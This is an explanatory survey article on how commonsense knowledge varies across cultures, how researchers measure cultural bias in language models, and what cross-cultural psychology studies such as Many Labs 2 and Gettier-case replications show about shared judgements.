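# Cultural variation in commonsense knowledge, and which cultural biases a language model may have

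## What is commonsense knowledge, and what counts as a cultural bias in it?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, commonsense knowledge is the everyday knowledge that members of a group expect one another to have and so rarely state, such as that lemons are sour or that a mother is older than her child. People rely on it to follow conversations and guess what strangers will do, and AI researchers have spent decades trying to supply machines with it. Some of it holds everywhere, but much of it, such as what colour a bride wears or which side of the road to drive on, varies between societies. A system that learns mostly from American text may give American answers to everybody. Researchers call this cultural bias, though they use the phrase for several different faults.

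*What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed definitions of the term in AI and found that almost all recent work goes back to one from 2004 by Liu and Singh, who wrote of a "technical sense" that covers the millions of basic facts and understandings most people possess. Unlike "common sense" in ordinary English, the term does not imply good judgment, so a reckless person can have plenty of commonsense knowledge. Philosophers reserve "knowledge" for true beliefs, but commonsense knowledge in this sense can include popular errors.

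Commonsense knowledge also differs from encyclopedic knowledge. The instructions to annotators in *CRoW* (2023), a test of commonsense reasoning, classify "Lemons are sour" as commonsense and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as encyclopedic, because anyone can look up a capital. *Commonsense Knowledge in Wikidata* (2020) defines commonsense knowledge as knowledge that concerns kinds of things rather than particular ones and takes no special training. By this definition, the fact that houses have rooms is commonsense knowledge, but the fact that the Palace of Versailles has 700 rooms is not.

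The line between commonsense and reference knowledge is not always clear in practice. Do and colleagues had three annotators sort 100 questions from each of two popular commonsense tests, and about 27% of one sample and 56% of the other turned out to need reference knowledge instead. The two features that best separated the kinds were whether people learn the fact from their own experience and whether it rests only on mutual belief. Driving on the left is commonsense knowledge by the definition at the top of this section, because few people learn which side to drive on by reading the statute and everyone on the road expects everyone else to know it. Researchers who study culture generally treat it that way too, although Do and colleagues' account would exclude it as a written law.

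### Knowledge graphs and language models

A knowledge graph stores statements as triples, in which a named relation links a subject to an object. Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues give the example (Bob Dylan, type, singer-songwriter) in *Machine Knowledge* (2021). Commonsense graphs describe everyday things, as in (apple, IsA, fruit), which *A Survey of Knowledge-Intensive NLP with Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) takes from the graph ConceptNet. People write the statements by hand, as they did for the pioneering projects of the 1980s and 1990s, or programs extract them from web pages and other text. Either way, the content comes from somebody's everyday life, and the three parts of a triple don't record whose. Weikum and colleagues point out that some graphs attach dates to a triple, so that Dylan's marriage to Sara Lownds holds from 1965 to 1977. A triple linking wedding dresses to white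 could include a place in the same way, but the format doesn't require it.

A language model keeps no list of statements. It is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, set out the steps: the model turns the tokens x₁, …, xₜ into numbers, passes these through many layers of calculation, and ends with a score s for every token v in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

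P(v | x₁, …, xₜ) = exp(sᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ)

The program builds an answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text before picking the next. *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (Choi, 2022) compares this to thinking out loud.

A language model gets its commonsense knowledge from training, which repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives higher probability to the words that actually come next in a very large body of text, the corpus. It learns, for example, to favour "sour" after "lemons are". A further stage, post-training, shapes how the model answers people. The trained model holds its knowledge as tendencies to favour some words over others. When describing a wedding dress, it may favour "white" or "red", depending on what the writers of the corpus wrote and on the words that come before. An earlier mention of Delhi in the conversation can shift this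 tendency.

### What varies, and in what way

Cultural commonsense is commonsense knowledge that most people in one group share and most outsiders do not. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. Wedding dresses are typically red in China, India and Vietnam, but not in Italy or France. Visitors bring a gift in Romania, Japan and Russia, but not in the United States or Finland. The paper cites no survey for either list, and some Americans may dispute the second because they take wine to dinner parties. The examples illustrate the concept better than they show which countries follow each custom.

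*Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) adds the question of which side of the road to drive on. It argues that more training text helps a model learn facts that hold everywhere, such as that objects fall when dropped, because more writers will have mentioned them. More text may not help with questions that have several correct answers. For example, a million more reports of white wedding dresses do not make "white" more correct for a bride who will wear red.

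Common sense includes several kinds of knowledge. One kind is physical regularities, such as that water flows downhill and dropped cups fall. Most of these hold for everyone. Veselovsky and colleagues mention an exception: pumpkins are mostly green in Japan and orange in English-speaking countries. A Japanese speaker and an American can therefore disagree about the colour of a pumpkin and both be right about the ones they know.

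Conventions are practices that people follow largely because others around them do. Driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right, as long as everyone uses the same side, and white is no better a colour for a wedding than red. A statement about a place's conventions is correct if it matches what people there do.

Evaluative norms are standards for what is good, polite, shameful or wrong. They differ from descriptions of what people do, because someone can accept that guests bring a gift without agreeing that a guest who comes empty-handed is rude. AI researchers often group the two together. *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (2023), for instance, counts norms, customs and practices as social commonsense. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the distinction.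 It reviews 20 tests and separates those that treat culture as knowledge, such as foods and holidays, from those that treat it as preference, meaning shared moral, social and political attitudes.

### Why a country stands in for a culture

The phrase "most people in one group" doesn't specify the group, so researchers must choose one before they can test anything. In studies of commonsense knowledge, they usually group people by country. Shen and colleagues compare five countries. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) compares ten and describes grouping by country as common practice. It is less common in AI research on culture more broadly, where *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) found that 36% of 57 papers used nationality. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 375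 papers, lists both languages and countries among the stand-ins researchers use for culture.

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) tested that assumption on 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation lies within countries. The paper also lists several decent reasons for using countries to stand for cultures. Governments, school systems and media have mostly stopped at the border, and for most of history travel across it was slow and expensive, so people in the same country grew up with much the same influences. Economic and social statistics also come by country.

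Welzel (2021), in *Nationology*, still defends comparing values by nation. He argues that once researchers average people's values over towns or regions, nations account for most of the remaining differences, and ethnic, linguistic or religious groupings add almost nothing. This is compatible with the finding of Taras and colleagues, because averaging removes the differences between individuals that they counted. Nationality is a poor guide to one person's values but a much better guide to how the average town in one country differs from the average town in another.

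Both results concern values, though, and the pattern may differ for customs. Madhusudan and colleagues asked people from five regions of India questions about daily life. Every region had a clear answer to 132 of the questions, but all five gave the same answer to only 52 of those. The label "Indian common sense" is therefore only approximate, as are other national labels.

### Several faults with one name

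*FORK* (Palta and Rudinger, 2023), a small test about food customs, defines a system as culturally biased if it has either of two faults. It may systematically favor one culture's answers when the answer to a question depends on culture, or it may be more accurate about some cultures than others when the question names the culture.

The difference in accuracy is a coverage gap, meaning that the system has less knowledge of one culture than of another. For example, Shen and colleagues asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4 the same set of questions in English for several countries. It answered 81% correctly for the United States and 44% for Iran.

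A system has a default bias when it answers from one culture's standpoint even though the question names no culture. Palta and Rudinger give the example of when one drinks soup during a meal. An American might say before the main dish, and a Chinese diner might say after it. A system that regularly answers "before" when the question names no country is defaulting to the American answer.

Their definition leaves out prejudice, in which a system attributes a demeaning trait to a whole group. A model that completes "lawyers are" with "dishonest" and presents this as fact would be a mild case. AlKhamissi and colleagues put tests for such stereotypes in a separate category, "culture as bias", where the aim is to reduce harm.

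These faults can occur separately. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green". The model had learned the colour of Japanese pumpkins but did not use it for a person writing in Japanese, so it showed a default bias without a knowledge gap.

Miao and colleagues found a similar split in newer models. After one or two hints, such as the name of a French shop, the models could nearly always identify where the user came from, yet they often failed to give a temperature or a price in that country's units. Telling them to work out the user's background first closed much of the gap, especially in larger models. Without hints, the models' defaults were only partly American. They mostly declined to guess a country and named the United States most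 often when they did guess, but they tended to use metric rather than American units.

A model can have a coverage gap without a default bias. A model that knows far more about American life than Iranian life could still ask which country the user means, or decline to answer. In experiments by Veselovsky and colleagues, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of questions about cities when nothing indicated a country.

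Prejudice can grow as coverage improves, because a system that learns what people in a society commonly believe will also learn what they commonly believe about their neighbours. Zhou and colleagues describe a conflict between two aims of researchers, who want systems to adapt to a culture but not to repeat reductive stereotypes. They also argue that programs that mine online discussion for cultural facts mainly collect stereotypes, because such discussion records what people say about groups, which can differ from what the groups do.

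"Bias" also has a meaning in this field that does not imply a fault. Suppose a learning program sees two points on a graph, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line y = x and the curve y = x² both pass through them, but at x = 2 the line predicts 2 and the curve predicts 4. Both fit the data equally well, so the program can make a prediction only if something in its design favors one shape over the other. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces this point to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the examples. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) calls it inductive bias and treats it as unavoidable. A language model's tendency to follow "lemons are" with "sour" is a bias in a similarly harmless sense, because it reflects a regularity the model has picked up from text, and the model would be useless without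 such regularities.

The word "bias" has two meanings, so people who object to cultural bias are not asking for the impossible. A program must prefer some generalisations over others to learn anything, but it can do this without a default bias towards one culture. For example, a program that responds to a question with "in which country?" has learned a good deal and shows no default bias.

Asking every time would be tiresome, however, and Miao and colleagues concede that what people should want from language models here "is still debatable". A model could answer a question about wedding dresses with white, red, a list of countries or a question back, and each reply suits some users better than others. A belief that demeans people can be as ordinary in a society as a belief about wedding dresses. When a belief is common sense in one society but not in another, may a knowledge system answer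 from it if the user has named no society? May it assert the belief as true, or only report that people there hold it? What rule would settle both questions for beliefs about roads and beliefs about people alike?

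## How far do people in one society agree on what is common sense?

In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, Whiting and Watts (2024) were the first to try to measure how widely people share the beliefs they call common sense. Common sense is usually defined as whatever sensible people agree on, and sensible people as those who have common sense. Liu (2024) notes that this is circular in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides about the study. Whiting and Watts instead asked a large number of people what they believed, without deciding in advance which of them were sensible.

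### Rating 4,407 claims

They collected 4,407 short claims that someone had treated or presented as self-evident, ranging from "A ball is round" to "Rudeness is the weak man's imitation of strength". *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025), which later used the same data to test language models, lists the sources. Volunteers supplied 1,462 of the claims on request, and another 1,278 came from the knowledge graphs ConceptNet and ATOMIC. The remaining 1,667 were aphorisms and claims from news stories and American campaign emails.

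In September 2022, 2,046 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, each rated 50 claims picked at random. They said whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would. About 23 people rated each claim.

Whiting and Watts gave every claim two scores. The first, consensus, measures how far opinion is from an even split:

consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|

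It is 0 when half the raters agree and 1 when all of them do. It is also 1 when all of them disagree, since they then share the view that the claim is false. The second score, awareness, is the share of raters who correctly predict which side the majority takes. The overall score, which Whiting and Watts call commonsensicality, is the geometric mean of the two:

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

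The geometric mean is low if either consensus or awareness is low. A claim with a consensus of 1 and an awareness of 0 scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues use the example "Experience is imperative to run a country". Of the 22 people who rated this claim, 19 agreed with it and 21 expected most others to agree. Its consensus is therefore 0.73, its awareness is 0.95 and its commonsensicality is 0.83.

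Each person also gets a commonsensicality score, which is the geometric mean of their consensus and awareness. Consensus is the share of claims on which they side with the majority, and awareness is the share on which they correctly predict the majority's side. Someone with a consensus of 0.80 and an awareness of 0.70 has a commonsensicality of √(0.80 × 0.70), or about 0.75.

The median person scored 79% and the median claim 70%. These scores are on different scales, because a claim that splits raters evenly has a consensus of zero, while a person who answers by tossing a coin still sides with the majority about half the time. For example, a claim would score 70% if 77% of raters agreed with it and 91% correctly predicted that most would agree.

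### Which claims people agree on

Nguyen and colleagues found that claims raters classed as facts scored about nine points higher on average than those they classed as opinions. Claims about the physical world also scored higher than claims about society, and literal statements scored higher than figures of speech. For example, only 12 of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. Liu reports higher scores for technology, natural science and geography, and lower scores for philosophy, social science and religion. *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, a page from Watts's CSSLab at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that people consistently overestimated how many others would agree with religious claims, but guessed almost exactly right for technical ones.

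Liu adds that the claims people offered when asked directly scored higher than those that writers had used to support an argument. This makes sense, because people rarely need to argue for what everyone already accepts, such as that balls are round. Collecting what people call "common sense" in print is therefore a poor way to find out what they all take for granted.

According to *Common sense is not actually very common*, a press report on the study, about 44% of claims passed a threshold of 75%, but only 6.6% passed if everyone had to agree. Given the median claim's score, a column in the Taipei Times (2024) went too far in saying that people shared only concrete observations, such as that gravity makes things fall.

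Both numbers depend on the study's design as well as on what Americans believe. Unanimity becomes less likely as more people are asked. If 97% of the population accepts a claim, 23 randomly chosen people will all accept it only about half the time. The results also depend on the mix of claims, and more than a third of these were aphorisms or came from news and politics. A list of only claims like "A ball is round" would presumably have shown far more agreement.

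Whiting told Penn Today that age, education and political leaning made little difference to a person's score, while the ability to understand other people's thoughts did make a difference. These results don't rule out subcultures in American common sense, because the score measures how often someone agrees with the majority, not which claims they agree on. If a Democrat and a Republican each agreed with the majority on 40 of 50 claims, the ten exceptions could be different for each.

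### Sharing one belief and sharing many

Most people might agree on each claim taken singly while few agree on many claims at once. Whiting and Watts's other measure, "pq common sense", covers agreement on many claims at once, and gives the share p of people who respond the same way to a share q of the claims. For example, if two of three people match on two of three claims and the third person matches nobody, then p is 2/3 when q is 2/3.

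To calculate this for the whole study, the researchers would have needed every person's response to every claim, about nine million in all, but they had 102,300. They trained a statistical program to predict the rest from the raters' demographics and the type of claim, as CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* explains. Each response combined whether the person agreed with the claim and whether they expected others to agree, so the program chose among four possibilities. The researchers then took 50 claims and searched for the largest groups of people whose responses matched.

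Liu reports that the groups were small, with only about 8% of people sharing a quarter of the claims and almost nobody sharing half. Even these figures are probably too high, because the program tended to predict more agreement than there was.

An 8% overlap is compatible with large majorities agreeing on every claim, because small disagreements add up quickly. A quarter of 50 claims is about 13. If 82% of people take the majority side on each of those 13, and the dissenters are a different random set each time, the share who take the majority side on all 13 is 0.82¹³, or about 8%. Whiting told Penn Today that each person's idea of common sense may be "uniquely their own". That seems right about a person's whole set of beliefs, but not about most of the beliefs in it.

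### What the sample can and cannot show

Nguyen and colleagues state that all but ten of the people originally recruited were from the United States. About 62% of the final sample had at least a four-year degree, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by almost two to one. Everyone answered in English. The study therefore covers only part of the US population, whose members may agree with each other more than Americans as a whole do. It can't show how American common sense differs from that of other societies, and Penn Today describes work across cultures as a logical next step. Raters also had to decide for themselves who "most other people" were.

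It is also hard to tell what the disagreement consists of, because the percentage of people who agree with a claim doesn't show whether the rest think differently or just don't know. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the raters into two random halves and compared the scores that each half gave to the same claims. The correlation was only 0.60, where 1 would mean a perfect match. They take this as evidence that people differ a great deal in what they find obvious. Some of the mismatch must be noise, though, since each half had only 11 or 12 raters per claim, and some raters may have been guessing or not paying attention.

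### Finding the answers from agreement alone

Anthropologists had met this difficulty long before. A researcher who arrives in an unfamiliar place doesn't know the right answers to questions about local life, or which locals know them. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement alone. Their intuition was that people who know a subject agree with each other more than people who don't, as tennis players do about the rules of tennis.

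The cultural consensus model assumes that a group has a single answer key, which is correct by the group's own standards, and that people answer independently of one another. It also assumes that each person's chance of knowing the answer, called their competence (D), is the same for every question, meaning that the questions are equally hard. Someone who doesn't know an answer picks at random among the L options.

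Two people, i and j, can then give the same answer in several ways. Both may know it. One may know it while the other guesses right. Or neither may know it and they happen to make the same guess. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected agreement:

Dᵢ Dⱼ + (1 − Dᵢ Dⱼ)/L

For example, two people with competences of 0.8 and 0.6 should agree on 74% of yes/no questions, where L is 2. The product of their competences is 0.48, and adding half of the remaining 0.52 gives 0.74.

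The researcher works in the other direction, from agreement to competence. If two people agree on 74% of yes/no questions, their competences multiply to 0.48, but 0.8 and 0.6 are not the only pair with that product. A third person's answers let the researcher work out each competence. Suppose that this person's agreement with the first implies a product of 0.40, and with the second a product of 0.30. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.40 and dividing by 0.30 gives 0.64, the square of the first person's competence, so that competence is 0.8. The second person's is 0.6 and the third's is 0.5. With more people there are more equations than unknowns, so the researcher looks for the competences that fit best.

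The last step is to work out the answer key, giving more weight to the answers of more competent people. On a yes/no question, a person with a competence of 0.8 is right 90% of the time, counting lucky guesses, and a person with a competence of 0.2 is right 60% of the time. If the first says yes and the second says no, the probability that the answer is yes is about 86%. Yes would still be more likely if five people with a competence of 0.2 all said no, so the inferred answer is not always the majority's.

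Romney and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge, where they could check the results. They gave 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, 40 true-or-false questions and estimated each student's competence without using the answer key. The estimates correlated at 0.93 with those based on the students' actual scores. The method identified the correct answer to 39 of the 40 questions, and to 37 when it used only four of the students, two strong and two weak.

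### One answer key or several

All this depends on the group having a single answer key, which can be tested. If there is one key, the agreement between any two people, corrected for lucky guesses, is the product of their competences, so one competence score per person is enough to predict the whole table of who agrees with whom. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, breaks such a table into patterns and gives each an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. With a single key, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, the rest should be small, and everyone should have a positive score on the first pattern. For the students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

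In one Guatemalan town, much the same people passed the test on one topic and failed it on another. When 24 residents sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, the first pattern in their answers accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%, so they clearly shared a view. All of them classed measles as contagious and arthritis as not. When 23 residents said whether the same diseases needed hot or cold medicines, the first two patterns were nearly equal, at 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores on the first. Romney and colleagues checked whether the other 12 formed a culture of their own and found that they didn't agree among themselves either. The town evidently had a common sense about contagion but not about remedies, so it is risky to infer from a group's agreement on one topic that it shares a culture on another.

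The method can treat a shared mistake as knowledge, because it assumes that people who don't know an answer will guess independently. This is why it got one answer wrong for the students, most of whom mistakenly thought that the star of *Spartacus* had the last name Burton. It also works poorly when people are confident of wrong answers, although Romney and colleagues think this is probably a good feature, because a group full of such people would hardly have a common culture. Differences in difficulty between questions did little harm in their simulations, but they advise against relying too heavily on the inferred answer to any single question. If the average correlation between people's answers is much below 0.3, the model's assumptions probably don't hold.

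For cultural knowledge, a more serious problem is that the test can miss a minority. In a hypothetical sample of 40 people who all know their own group's customs perfectly, 32 share one answer key and the other eight share another, which differs on one yes/no question in five. The first eigenvalue is about 35 and the second is under 5, a wider gap than the students had, and everyone's score on the first pattern is positive, so a researcher could easily conclude that there was one culture. The model would then return the larger group's answer to every question and give the other eight people a competence of about 0.7, as if they were slightly ignorant members of the larger group's culture.

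### What a stored majority answer leaves out

Anyone who builds a collection of common knowledge has the same problem, usually with less information. Among people who rated the statement "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed, compared with 57% for the statement about success and showing up. A knowledge graph that keeps whatever most people accept would include both, without marking the second as a claim that almost half of people reject.

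Storing the percentage next to each claim would fix that, but it would not show whether the people in the minority have anything in common. Suppose that 80% of people give the majority answer to each of ten questions. If the same 20% dissent every time, they may well be a subculture with its own ten answers, like a region of India with different customs from the rest. If the dissenters are a different random set each time, there is no subculture, and only about 11% of people give all ten majority answers.

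*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* suggests that stable differences of this kind exist even where people would least expect them. Participants judged how similar common animals were to one another, and did the same for politicians. They repeated some judgements, so the researchers could separate real differences between people from inconsistency in one person's answers. The researchers found that people in one population had several distinct concepts behind the same word. Detecting this required knowing which answers came from the same person, and a list of majority answers doesn't include that information.

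## Which everyday judgements differ between cultures?

For a long time, psychologists drew conclusions about human judgement mostly from studies of Americans and Europeans. Between 2003 and 2007, about 96% of the people studied in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries, which had about 12% of the world's population. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued in *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010) that generalising from these studies was a mistake, because people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies often differ from everyone else, even in how they see and reason.

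The samples were clearly narrow, but how unusual WEIRD people are depends on the kind of judgement. When researchers repeated several of the best-known comparisons with more people in more places, some of the differences shrank or disappeared, and others remained.

### Seeing and styles of thinking

One of the paper's examples was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point inward and those on the other point outward. In data from the 1960s, American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer. The San, foragers in the Kalahari Desert, were barely affected. A popular explanation was that people who grow up among square rooms and straight-edged furniture learn to treat angles as clues to distance, and so misjudge the lines.

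Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, gathered evidence against this explanation. The illusion still works with curved lines, and even with dots, according to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*. It also fools some fish. People evidently don't need carpentry to see the illusion, although it could be stronger in some societies than in others. Other illusions may vary more. Researchers showed a wider set to people in British and American cities, a Namibian town and rural Namibian villages, and found large differences, including in the café wall illusion, in which staggered rows of tiles make parallel lines seem to tilt.

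In *The Geography of Thought*, the psychologist Richard Nisbett made the broader claim that Westerners tend to think analytically, focusing on separate objects, while East Asians tend to think holistically, seeing objects as part of a context. *Investigating the Geography of Thought Across Eleven Countries* (Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim on 993 university students. The students did three quick visual tasks that involved either picking out a small shape within a pattern or recognising a large pattern made of many small parts. The researchers used reaction times to estimate how analytic and how holistic each student was.

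The countries differed, but not as the theory predicted. Students in the Philippines performed much like students in Slovakia, according to University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026). The theory also links individualism to analytic thinking, but a country's individualism was associated with both thinking styles.

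This is better evidence against a general divide between the West and everyone else than against Nisbett's original comparison, because Taiwan was the only East Asian country of the 11. *East-West Revisited* still found the expected difference between American and Chinese participants on a classic test of holistic and analytic thinking. But the same two groups did equally well at drawing analogies between two scenes, which should favour holistic thinkers if they pay more attention to how things relate. Americans and Chinese people seem to differ on some tasks, but this doesn't amount to two general ways of thinking.

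### Knowing and only believing

Nisbett's theory also led to a well-known claim about what people count as knowledge. By a traditional definition, someone knows something if they believe it, it is true, and they have good reason to believe it. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier described cases, now called Gettier cases, that meet all three conditions but don't seem to be knowledge, because the belief is true only by luck.

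For example, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob believes that she drives an American car. He isn't aware that a thief has taken the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Bob's belief is reasonable and true, but the car he has in mind is gone. Most philosophers say he doesn't know that Jill drives an American car.

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave students at Rutgers University in New Jersey a story about Bob, who thinks his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. Bob is unaware that her Buick was stolen and that she replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Almost 30% of the Western students said that Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car. More than half of the East Asian students said so, as did over 60% of those with family origins in India,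 Pakistan or Bangladesh. Weinberg and colleagues had predicted the East Asian result because Richard Nisbett's research suggested that East Asians were more likely to group things by similarity, and Bob's case looks a lot like ordinary knowledge. They argued that philosophers could not build a theory of knowledge on their own intuitions if other groups had different ones.

The study had serious weaknesses. All the students attended one American university, so it compared ethnic groups within the United States rather than people in different countries. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) note in *A Large Multilab Cross-Cultural Conceptual Replication of Turri et al. (2015)* that it was also too small and had no control stories. They also note that later studies in several countries didn't find the difference. One of these studies covered the United States, Brazil, India and Japan.

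Hall and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 4,826 people in 19 countries and territories. They repeated a different study, by the philosopher John Turri and colleagues, which had found that people treat one type of Gettier case much like ordinary knowledge. In this type, someone happens to pick out the one real object among many convincing fakes.

Each participant read three stories, in which an ecologist called Darrel identifies an animal, Gerald identifies a building, and Emma picks out a diamond. Every story had three versions, with the character's belief true in the ordinary way, true only by luck, or false. Each participant saw one story of each kind. The table gives the share of people who said the character knew.

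| Story | Ordinary true belief | True by luck | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel (animal) | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald (building) | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Emma (diamond) | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| All three | 57% | 43% | 18% |

People were only 14 percentage points less likely to call a belief knowledge when it was true by luck. The paper's summary reports that they were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary case, but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the percentages is about 1.3.

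The choice of story made a bigger difference than luck did. People were about twice as likely to say that Darrel knew as that Emma did, even when neither was lucky. Hall and colleagues suggest this is because Darrel is an expert, while participants read that Emma can't tell a diamond from a fake. Where people lived made almost no difference to how readily they attributed knowledge.

These results don't establish that everyone shares one concept of knowledge. Even in the ordinary case, 43% of answers were that the character didn't know. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 25, and none of the sites was in South Asia, Africa or Latin America. The researchers excluded almost half of the people who took part, mostly for failing a comprehension question about the stories. Still, if the gap between Western and East Asian students at Rutgers had reflected a general cultural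 difference, a study this large should probably have found some sign of it.

Philosophers who run such experiments disagree about how much intuitions differ between groups. In Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, Joshua Knobe argues that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly similar across groups. Edouard Machery and Stich reply with a list of 90 studies, covering more than 75,000 people, that report differences. Knobe responds that many of these studies compare people with different personalities or ways of thinking, and that in the cross-cultural ones the similarities are more striking than the differences.

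Knobe and his critics, Machery and Stich, sometimes draw opposite conclusions from the same result. In one set of studies, ordinary people in many countries agreed that how much is at stake doesn't affect whether someone knows something. Knobe counts this as agreement between cultures. Machery and Stich count it as a difference between groups, because many philosophers disagree with that judgement. Knobe's interpretation is better for deciding whether common sense varies between cultures, because professional philosophers are not a culture in the relevant sense. Machery's own data on Gettier cases also support Knobe, who notes that most participants in a study of 23 countries gave the answer that philosophers usually give.

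### Could the large studies have found a difference?

The broadest evidence for similarity comes from Many Labs 2, published in 2018. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated 28 psychology experiments with 15,305 people at 125 sites in 36 countries. By the usual statistical standard, 15 of the 28 original effects replicated. The results varied little between sites, and failures to replicate did not seem to depend on where the experiment was run. When the team divided the countries into more and less WEIRD, only three effects differed significantly between the two groups.

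Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (2024), argue that Many Labs 2 was poorly suited to testing the influence of culture. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan are co-authors, so they were partly defending their own argument. The paper acknowledges that Klein and colleagues had called the comparison exploratory. Other researchers have relied on it anyway, and about 50 of the 403 papers checked cited Many Labs 2 in connection with culture.

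Their first objection is that Many Labs 2 chose its experiments and sites without a theory of where culture should matter. One of the experiments had originally found that people in the United States and Hong Kong associated the north and south of a city with different things. Many Labs 2 repeated it in many other countries, although there was no reason to expect north and south to have the same associations everywhere.

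The samples were also less diverse than you might expect from the number of countries. About 39% of participants were in the United States, and the rest came largely from universities. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured the cultural distance between countries using answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. On their scale, the most distant countries are about 0.3 from the United States, and Germany is 0.069 from it. The average Many Labs 2 site was only 0.055 away, closer than Germany.

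Many Labs 2 also assigned each participant the culture of the country where they took the test. About 16% of participants were born elsewhere, rising to 61% in the United Arab Emirates. The study's division of sites into two groups put Chile with Germany and Sweden, but nearby Uruguay in the other group. The American University of Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates, has gold-plated pillars, but the study classed it as not rich.

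To find out how much these problems mattered, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues simulated projects like Many Labs 2 in which they controlled the influence of culture. They set the size of an effect in country i as

dᵢ = d_USA × (1 − k × cᵢ / c_max)

Here d_USA is the size of the effect in the United States, cᵢ is the country's cultural distance from the United States, and c_max is the largest such distance. k sets how much the effect shrinks with cultural distance. If k is 0, the effect is the same everywhere, and if k is 1, it disappears in the most distant country. With k at 1, an effect of 0.35 in the United States, which is typical for social psychology, would be 0.175 in a country half as culturally distant as the most distant one.

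Each strength of cultural influence, k, was simulated 1,000 times. When k was 1, the comparison of more and less WEIRD countries detected the influence only 28% of the time. When k was 0.5, meaning that the effect halves in the most distant country, the comparison detected it 4% of the time. A project like this would therefore usually miss even a strong cultural influence.

If all 28 effects had been of typical size, the test should have flagged about eight if culture had a strong influence, one if it had a moderate influence, and almost none if it had no influence. It flagged three, so a moderate influence is plausible. But this comparison is rough, because the effects ranged from very large to nonexistent, and a nonexistent effect can't vary with culture.

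Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also reanalysed the real data with their finer measure of cultural distance. The differences became slightly larger, but the conclusions didn't change much. They attribute this to the same lack of statistical power. That explanation is reasonable, but it means they haven't shown that culture matters for these effects either. Many Labs 2 is good evidence that effects don't fail to replicate simply because researchers tested them in the wrong place, but it provides little evidence about how much people differ across the world.

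### Right and wrong

Moral judgements show clearer differences. In *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment* (2016), the anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues asked 322 people in ten societies to judge stories about wrongs such as theft and physical harm. In some stories the person acted on purpose, and in others by accident. Two of the societies were Western, one in Los Angeles and one in rural Ukraine. The other eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers.

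People in every society took intention into account to some extent, but how much they did so varied greatly. In Los Angeles, people judged an accident much less bad than a deliberate act, while on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, intention made little difference. Many Western readers would have called it common sense that accidents deserve less blame. The samples were small, with about 32 people per society, but unlike Many Labs 2, Barrett and colleagues took a judgement that Western psychologists had widely assumed to be universal and tested it in societies with very different ways of life.

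The Moral Machine was an online game in which players decided whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes failed. It had far more participants but a narrower range of people. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, players preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries and stronger in a group that included much of Latin America.

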